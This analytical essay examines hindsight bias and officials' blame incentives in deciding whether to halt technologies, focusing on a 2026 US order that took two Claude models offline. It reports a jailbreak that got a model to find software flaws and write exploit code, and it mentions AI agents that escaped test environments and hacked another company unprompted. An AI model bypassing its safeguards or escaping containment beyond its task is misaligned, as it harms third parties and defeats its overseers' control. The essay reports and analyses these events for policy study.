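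A police search is probably the closest comparison to a halt, since both interfere with somebody on suspicion. Kamin and Rachlinski cite an experiment in which students and people called for jury service sympathised more with a man suing the police over a search when the officers had found nothing, although what a search finds has no bearing on whether it is legal. Unlike a search, a halt often doesn't show whether the suspicion was correct.

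Officials who halt a technology are probably judged less harshly in hindsight. Gordon reports that hindsight bias is stronger for surprising outcomes and for bad ones, and an uneventful year after a halt is neither. The exception would be a halt that does obvious harm, like the closure of European airspace in 2010.

### Which decisions get an inquiry

Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions to examine decisions that turned out well. The loss of Challenger led to a presidential commission, and the hole at Davis-Besse led to investigations by the inspector general and by Congress's auditors. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his work, Fischhoff recalls that investigators of the attack on Pearl Harbor blamed the navy's commander there for missing signals "buried in noise".

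Courts also punish people for missing a danger. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn people about an earthquake that killed about 300 in L'Aquila. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) see this as hindsight bias, but that may be too simple, because prosecutors accused the group of falsely reassuring residents, which can be wrong whether or not an earthquake follows. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

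Officials accused of false alarms more often face hearings, lawsuits and hostile press coverage than formal inquiries. The shutdown of five reactors in 1979 brought angry letters and a bill in Congress, and the FDA's slowness brought hearings on the "drug lag". But the US health secretary commissioned a full review of the swine flu vaccinations, which had injured people, and after a change of government, New Zealand's second COVID-19 inquiry examined whether restrictions had lasted too long. These exceptions suggest that a halt or precaution can also get a formal inquiry if it has identifiable victims or if new leaders want to examine their predecessors' decisions.

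It is hard to say how much more often inquiries follow a failure to halt a harmful technology than a needless halt. The famous cases are a poor sample, since few people hear of a needless halt that nobody investigated.

The halting-threshold formula shows why the proportion matters. Suppose inquiries follow 90% of misses and 10% of false alarms, and that without hindsight 24% of inquiries into either error would blame the official. The chance of blame is then 21.6% for a miss and 2.4% for a false alarm, and an official who wanted only to avoid blame would halt at 2.4 / (2.4 + 21.6), or 10%. If hindsight raises the 24% to 57% for both errors, as it did for the flood, blame becomes more likely for either error, but the threshold stays at 10%. If hindsight affects only misses, the threshold falls to about 4.5%. It would rise again if people also came to see correct halts as needless.

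Inquiries also have a selection problem, because after a disaster investigators find the warning that proved right and may never see the similar ones that came to nothing. If a regulator gets 500 such warnings for every accident, a rule of acting on all of them would have prevented the accident but would also have meant acting on 499 false alarms. That might be worth it, but investigators can't tell without counting the other warnings. Gordon discusses including more incidents in the analysis as one remedy.

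Gordon also describes a training exercise in which Israeli intelligence officers receive a disguised version of the information that was available before the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Year after year, the trainees fail to predict the attack. This is an anecdote Gordon heard from former officers, but it suggests that the warnings were less clear than Israelis later believed. The exercise doesn't show that the government was right to be unprepared. A trainee who put the chance of an attack at 20% would have failed to predict the war, yet a 20% chance may be enough to justify calling up reserves.

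### Correcting for hindsight

Careful investigators reconstruct what officials knew on each date and which alternatives they had. Neustadt and Fineberg did both for the swine flu programme. They recorded the odds that advisers had privately given, and they judged officials against the option of storing the vaccine, which one adviser had raised at the time. An inquiry limited to such options can't condemn officials for missing an idea that nobody had until later.

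A chronology does not fully remove hindsight from an inquiry, because someone who knows the outcome chooses what goes into it. The students in Fischhoff's experiments changed their minds about which facts mattered even when they tried to ignore the outcome.

Some corrections work better than others. Kneer and Skoczen tried three on the story of the farmer:

| Correction | Effect |
|---|---|
| People estimate the risk before learning the outcome | Little change (the gap in blame was 0.56 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.70 without it) |
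| People read both possible endings and learn which one happened | The gap in blame fell from 0.94 to 0.48, and the gap in negligence nearly disappeared |
| An expert states what the risk was beforehand | The most effective of the three |

Reading both endings of the farmer's story helped, but the judge's advice to imagine alternatives in the drawbridge experiment did not. One likely reason is that the story spelled out the other ending, while the jurors had to think of one themselves. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier studies where imagining alternatives worked, participants had to state reasons or list facts. An inquiry could require its members to write the case for the official's decision before they criticise it.

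Experts who know about the disaster may be biased too. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving an expert witness only the information the defendant had at the time, though they admit this is impossible in well-known cases. For example, it would be hard to find a nuclear engineer who had not heard about Davis-Besse.

Using the official's own estimate avoids that difficulty but can excuse a poor estimate. An inquiry that accepted the NRC staff's low figure for the risk at Davis-Besse would have cleared them, although the figure left out corrosion. An inquiry therefore also has to ask whether the estimate was reasonable when the official made it.

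### What officials do when they expect an inquiry

Kamin and Rachlinski predict that people who expect biased courts will spend too much on precautions, though their own example shows that this isn't inevitable. If the chance of a flood was 7% a year and the city expected to lose every lawsuit, it would pay $70,000 a year on average, which is still less than the $100,000 it would cost to employ a bridge operator. An official in charge of the bridge might hire the operator anyway, because the official could lose their job over a flood, while the city would pay the operator's wages.

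In Bigus and Georgiou's model, auditors who expect hindsight bias from judges will probably take excessive care. Capping the damages they might owe, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, generally does not solve the problem. But for an auditor, extra care mostly means more checking of a company's accounts, so the result may be better evidence of how much work officials will do before a decision than of whether they will halt a technology.

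Both responses may have occurred the night before the Challenger launch, when Allan McDonald feared facing a board of inquiry and George Hardy asked for a signed recommendation.

Officials will probably halt a technology sooner when a halt is cheap and easy to reverse, and rely more on paperwork when it isn't. A dated, written estimate of the risk, with reasons, protects a careful official and gives investigators a record to compare with their own hindsight. But files also preserve warnings, and an official who expects investigators to find every warning obvious in retrospect has a reason to collect only reassuring advice.

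## June 2026, when the US government took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and within hours Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The US government had never before forced a frontier AI model off the market. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

Officials feared that people would use the models to attack computer systems. They did not accuse the models of acting against Anthropic or its customers, and Anthropic could switch the models off at any time.

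### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are versions of the same model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look dangerous.

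A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was worried about cyberattacks on banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also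 called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials that day and argued that the flaw was minor.

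The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department used its power to require an export licence by private letter. Rozenshtein (2026) considered this legal basis plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, while another lawyer called it "very shaky".

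On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

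### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of them. It had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and it said nobody had yet found a universal one. It also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. In the company's view, Amazon's prompts had unlocked one of these harmless behaviours.

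Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code for exploiting the one flaw.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask. Security leaders, including some at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued in an open letter that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

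The government described something much more serious. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. If so, the NSA may have confirmed only that the technique worked, which Anthropic did not dispute. Anthropic and the government disagreed over whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere.

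In the halting-threshold formula, the harm from a miss should include only harm that a halt would prevent. If attackers could use GPT-5.5 to do the same thing, taking Fable offline would have prevented almost none of the harm from this flaw.

A better argument for the halt is that one hole in the safeguards might be a sign of others. Suppose officials had put the chance that somebody would soon find a universal jailbreak at 5%. If a minor flaw is twice as likely to turn up in weak safeguards as in strong ones, Amazon's discovery should have raised that chance to about 9.5%. But if even the best safeguards have minor flaws, as Anthropic had warned, the chance should have stayed close to 5%. An official who knew little about jailbreaks could easily have thought the discovery more alarming than it was.

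Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no company can build. This amounted to demanding absolute proof of safety, whereas in the Davis-Besse case, staff had wanted proof of danger. The 90-minute deadline resembles the 48 hours that the nuclear regulator gave reactor owners in 1979, except that the regulator told the owners what error it had found.

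Anthropic eventually changed its safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic came to see the flaw as dangerous. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an open quarrel with the government could have interfered with the sale.

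### The government's reasons

Sacks and anonymous officials gave the first explanations, and they blamed Anthropic. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he refused, and officials reluctantly imposed the controls. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had never refused to fix anything. One White House official said "our hands were tied", which presents the halt as something Anthropic forced on the government.

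Officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic had earlier given access to a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Officials considered export controls then, but held off after Anthropic ended the company's access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a source who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned these suspicions when they discussed the order.

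Another official gave Axios a different reason, saying the model had to stay offline until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats this reason.

Each of these reasons would justify a different halt. A flaw in Fable's safeguards was a reason to withdraw Fable until Anthropic fixed the flaw, but not to take Mythos away from organisations that already had permission to use it with fewer safeguards. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos was a reason to check its users. A halt meant to give the government more time to prepare its defences would make sense even if the jailbreak was trivial, but a promise to fix the jailbreak would not have been enough to end it.

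Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing on 14 July. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), covered fines, tariffs and foreign software in cars but did not mention Anthropic. When Rep. Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's warning, Kessler would not confirm that it had happened. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because the law did not require it.

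When asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified the order, unless the researchers reached that opinion only after 12 June or considered the safeguards strong but not strong enough for a model this capable.

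### Who got the blame

Commissioner Schmidt had complained in 1974 that no committee ever investigated a refusal to approve a drug, but members of Congress questioned this halt within days. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked to see the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

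Other lawmakers were divided. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* quotes Sen. Angus King, who was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's known dislike of the company. Rep. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said it was right to treat AI hacking abilities as a matter of national security, but that the response should not deprive defenders of good tools. Sen. Mike Rounds, a Republican, said he would withhold judgment until officials had briefed him.

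Politicians in allied countries complained that their countries could lose access to American technology overnight. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the order a "wake-up call", and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). These users still had access to Anthropic's older models, which limited the harm. The organisations that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software had a harder time replacing it.

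The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, called the order deeply stupid but said Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked and continued the argument afterwards. He also conceded that the White House might prove right about the threat.

Five Democratic senators criticised the order in an August letter (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but objected to its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They also warned that the government "cannot be passive", citing an incident in July when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. An official reading the letter could expect criticism both for halting a model without clear rules and for failing to act while one caused harm.

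Almost no one seems to have blamed the government for letting the models launch. Officials blamed Anthropic. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), one official said the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. Another source close to the company said only that officials had known about the launch and not objected. If officials approved it, they reversed their own decision within three days, which is the opposite of escalation of commitment.

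*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay in Just Security, comes closest to criticizing the government for allowing the launch. It points out that Trump had scrapped an earlier scheme for collecting companies' safety-test results, and argues that the scheme was designed to reveal the kind of risk that officials were now reacting to. Such criticism was probably rare because nobody had connected an attack to Fable, and because Anthropic did not legally need permission to launch, so no official had signed an approval that critics could cite.

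The reaction shows that officials can expect plenty of blame for a halt that looks needless. It doesn't show whether they would have been blamed more for failing to halt a technology that then caused a disaster, because no such disaster happened.

The officials may well have expected more blame. By the morning of 12 June, the head of Amazon and at least five other companies had warned them. If hackers had then used Fable to attack a bank, reporters would quickly have found out who had received the warnings, which would have been as damaging as a leak of the swine flu memo in 1976. This is an inference about motive, since none of the officials said they feared blame.

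### Precaution, false alarm or pressure

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and called the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

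Officials denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and one told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Some of their behaviour is hard to explain as revenge. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos. They also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model while the controls were still in force, and they lifted the controls in under three weeks.

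Officials can also act from a grudge and an honest fear at the same time. If they distrust a company, they will discount its assurances, which makes the danger seem more likely. If they also care less about its losses, a false alarm seems less serious to them, and their threshold for ordering a halt falls. They could then sincerely believe a halt was justified on evidence that would not have persuaded them to halt a company they liked. The anonymous officials who complained about Anthropic's attitude and a lack of trust may have been describing something like this, which seems at least as likely as a deliberate plan to punish the company.

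On the public evidence, the alarm over Amazon's technique looks false, because other models could do the same things and the government has not publicly explained why that comparison is wrong. The order as a whole is harder to judge, because the government has not published its risk assessment or its evidence of Chinese access. The letter obtained by news organisations contained no details of the threat, and in August the senators still described the original concern as "undisclosed".

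Later events cannot settle the matter either. Fable came back with a new classifier, so a summer without attacks would not show that the original safeguards were good enough. The public had used the original version for only about three and a half days, too short a time to reveal much about a rare kind of attack. If officials had good evidence of a threat, they might have had to keep it secret to protect their sources. Secrecy makes a justified halt look much like a false alarm, and makes it harder to catch officials who invent a threat.

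### GPT-5.6, restricted before launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

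The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, not much less than the 18 days for which the government restricted Fable. But most customers had never used GPT-5.6, so they only had to wait longer for it, and hospitals and companies did not have to replace a tool they had already adopted. Because the restriction preserved the status quo, it also looked less like an act than the order to Anthropic did. Altman said only that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

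The comparison is an imperfect test of whether people object less to a halt before launch, because the government asked OpenAI but ordered Anthropic, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that argued. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI may therefore have muted its complaints. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the two cases together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", although it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

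Checking a model before launch avoids taking it away from people who depend on it. But in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner warns that testers and officials would be under pressure to rush these checks, because companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast. The drug reviewers who approved medicines just before their deadlines may have been under similar pressure. Toner would prefer regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is planned. Staff can misuse an unreleased model and adversaries can steal it, so a check just before launch could also come too late.

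## Why fear of blame may fail in a frontier AI emergency

If hackers had used Fable to attack a bank in June 2026, the officials who had received warnings would have been easy to blame. Officials facing a larger emergency might have less reason to fear blame. So many people might share responsibility for failing to halt the model that none of them expected to answer for it, and a bad enough disaster might leave nobody able to punish anyone. An official who cared mainly about blame would then delay longest in the most dangerous emergencies.

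### Whose job is the halt?

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many officials contribute to a decision. He rejected the two usual approaches. Holding whoever is at the top responsible can condemn a minister who knew nothing, and holding the whole organisation responsible blames even staff who objected. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

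Officials have excuses to match. Someone who let a dangerous AI model run could say that stopping it was up to another agency, or that nobody had passed on the test results. In the United States in late 2026, several organisations could make a case of this kind:

| Who might act | Why the halt could seem to be somebody else's job |
|---|---|
| The developer | Officials knew about the model and did not object |
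| The cloud company | It rents out computers and does not test what customers run on them |
| The Commerce Department's export bureau | Another office tests the models |
| The Department of Homeland Security | No law clearly tells it to shut down AI models |
| An allied government | The model runs on American computers |

A source close to Anthropic and the head of the export bureau both gave answers of this kind after the June order.

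By contrast, one official usually signs a halt. The official in the earlier example expected 9 units of blame for either error, which gave a halting threshold of 50%. If five organisations shared the blame for a miss equally, each would expect 1.8 units, while whoever signed a needless halt would still expect 9. The signer's threshold would rise to 9 / (9 + 1.8), or 83%.

The assumption that blame divides into equal shares is probably too pessimistic. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers are too quick to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. They distinguish a "responsibility void", where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. An AI accident seems more likely to fragment responsibility than to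 erase it. The developer might be responsible for weak safeguards and an official for ignoring a test result. Investigators can often identify a responsible individual as well. In the Davis-Besse case, nobody recorded how the staff voted, but the inspector general still traced the decision to one director.

### When nobody can hold an inquiry

Some AI disasters might leave nobody to investigate them. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations told the US Senate that the most advanced systems posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity". If half of all real dangers left nobody able to assign blame, the expected blame for a miss would fall from 9 to 4.5, and the official's threshold for halting would rise from 50% to 67%.

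Assuming that half of real dangers would be beyond punishment is extreme, since an accident that killed a million people would leave many survivors looking for someone to blame. If only 5% were beyond punishment, the expected blame for a miss would be 8.55 and the threshold would be 51%, which is hardly any change.

The more serious problem is that officials can be punished only so much, however great the harm. Suppose those 5% of dangers would each do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary miss. If an ordinary miss does 99 units of harm to society and a false alarm does 1, the average miss would now do about 5,000, and the public would want a halt once the probability of danger reached 0.02%. The official would still wait until it reached 51%, because the penalty for a miss would still be dismissal.

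The financial penalty a company can face is also limited. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could get.

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) treats the neglect of rare catastrophes as a distinct type of problem. Societies can learn from overfishing and agree on limits, but they have no such experience of a catastrophe that has never happened. The threat of punishment also deters people less than it should if the catastrophe would destroy the courts and governments that would punish them. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner gave a more ordinary reason for this neglect: politicians expect to have left office before an unlikely disaster occurs. That reason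 is weaker for AI if dangerous abilities arrive within a single term, as some developers predict.

### Officials would die too

An official who would not survive the disaster has a stronger reason to prevent it than fear of blame. Suppose the official counts their own death as a loss of 1,000 units, and half of all real dangers would kill them. The expected loss from a miss is then 4.5 from blame plus 500 from death, and the threshold falls from 67% to under 2%. Counting the deaths of the official's family would lower it further.

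This reply is strong, but it assumes a halt would save the official. If another company or country would soon build an equally dangerous model, stopping this one might do little good. Suppose the official thinks a halt has only a 1% chance of preventing the fatal disaster. Then the 500 units fall to 5, and the threshold goes back up to 9 / (9 + 4.5 + 5), or 49%.

The official also has to take the danger seriously. A threshold of 2% makes no difference to an official who puts the probability at one in a million. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes influential Republicans, including the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who dismiss most such fears as the hypotheticals of "doomers". But even Sacks conceded that the hacking risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

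### Falling behind China

American leaders often warn that a halt would set the United States back in its competition with China. In early November 2026, Reuters quoted President Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, say that even supporters of regulation worry that licensing would hurt American companies in that competition. They also say that the leading developers have suggested a coordinated slowdown but admit that none of them could bring it about alone.

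If a halt would give a rival government a dangerous lead, a false alarm does more harm, and officials should demand stronger evidence. But the amount of harm depends on how long the halt lasts. An 18-day interruption like the one in June gives a competitor much less time to catch up than a year-long ban.

Officials may also fear the accusation itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first week of December, members of both parties attacked the head of the chipmaker Nvidia at congressional hearings over the alleged diversion of its chips to China, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was expected to face a Senate committee on 17 December. A commerce secretary who halted an American model shortly before a Chinese company overtook it could expect unpleasant questions, whether or not the halt was the cause.

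### Short halts and worried voters

Officials can reduce the blame they expect for a false alarm by making the halt easy to reverse. Suppose a promise to review the decision within two weeks cut that expected blame from 9 to 3. If the expected blame for a miss was 4.5, the threshold for halting would fall from 67% to 40%.

The June order brought plenty of blame even though it was short. But officials had not publicly said what would end it, so it is a poor test of how much blame a halt with a fixed review date would bring.

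Some decisions to let a technology spread are much harder to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model for download, attackers can strip out its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want officials to prepare tests for such models in advance. They also point out that a few weeks may be enough for companies to repair software flaws a model has revealed, but not for a country to develop vaccines or stockpile protective equipment. A two-week halt would therefore provide much less protection against a model that helped people make biological weapons than against one that exposed software flaws.

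Even a brief halt can make the next danger harder for officials to detect. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that if developers think officials act arbitrarily, an executive who finds that a new model has dangerous biological abilities may hesitate to tell the government. Officials would then miss the dangers that companies concealed.

Public opinion may make halting easier. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. A worried public might be more willing to forgive a false alarm and to believe that an uneventful month proved the halt had worked. If this halved the expected blame for a false alarm to 4.5, it would cancel the effect of assuming that half of all real dangers were beyond punishment, and the threshold would return to 50%.

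Support for slowing AI in general is weaker evidence that people would support a particular halt. A voter who wants AI companies to move more slowly may still be angry when an assistant they use for work disappears overnight. People who supported the first COVID-19 lockdowns had already seen the epidemic abroad, but the first country to face an AI emergency would have no such example.

### Making companies pay for near misses

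Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in the worst disasters, after which courts cannot compensate anyone. He proposes that courts make AI developers pay punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

Suppose a model has a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer would never pay it. If the same fault also has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages after that accident. Before launching the model, the developer would then expect to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, for the risk of disaster.

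The sums quickly become too large to collect. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the same calculation would require $100 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Weil would therefore also require insurance that increased with a model's dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) advertisement for a talk on the proposal. The scheme includes strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

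A developer might also learn to prevent minor accidents without making a disaster less likely. In the example, halving the chance of a minor accident would halve the expected punitive damages to $5 million, even if the risk of disaster stayed the same. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants courts to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together, so that developers pay most for accidents they can prevent only by also reducing the risk of disaster. That makes sense in principle, but it is hard to see how a court would measure the connection when the disaster has never happened.

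*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three writers who thought liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrived. Relying on liability has a weakness when an official must decide whether to halt a technology, because the developer pays the damages and the official does not. Liability could still help, because a developer who expected large damages might withdraw a dangerous model before any official had to decide. But it would also give a hesitant official another excuse, that the company had every reason to stop and chose not to.

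Governments can hold officials to account for near misses by investigating them, as the United States did after Davis-Besse.

### Who answered for the escaped agents

AI developers had near misses of this kind in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* identifies the company as the AI startup Hugging Face.

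Within two days, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Lieu cited the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI and said the government needed "clear authority and process" for such decisions.

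Pressure on developers continued through the autumn. In their letter, ARI and its allies complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for compulsory independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The European Union may go further. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

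These responses support the view that people can be held to account for smaller AI accidents, but all of them are directed at companies. None of the people responding asked why an official had not stopped the tests, perhaps because no official clearly had that job. An official who does nothing about a second escape will have a weaker excuse, like the football coach who changed nothing after a defeat.

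### What the new bills would change

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | How models are tested | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Developers are liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties |
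| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test them | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations test them | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, would do most to weaken the excuses officials have when many people share responsibility. The commerce secretary could not easily say that stopping a model was somebody else's job, or that nobody in government had known about the danger when the government's own evaluators were working on site. They would test models before companies used them internally and before public release. Early testing matters because the models that escaped in July were still being tested. It would also let officials halt a model before anyone depended on it.

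Giving the job to one person does not by itself make that person more willing to halt. If it doubled the expected blame for both errors from 9 to 18, the threshold for halting would stay at 50%. If half of all real dangers could not lead to punishment, the threshold would be 67% with or without the doubling.

It also matters whether anyone else can step in. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a power similar to the one Commerce would get under the SAFE AI Act. If Congress passed both, each department might wait for the other to act, but one could still catch a danger the other missed. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says a draft that Anthropic circulated in October would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak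 AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The three December bills would at least leave stronger state laws in place, unlike a Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The MONITOR Act would change the default so that a new model stayed unreleased if officials did nothing. Omission bias and fear of blame would then both favour caution, as they usually do in drug approval. That advantage would end once officials approved the model, because to halt it they would have to take it away from its users and reverse their own decision.

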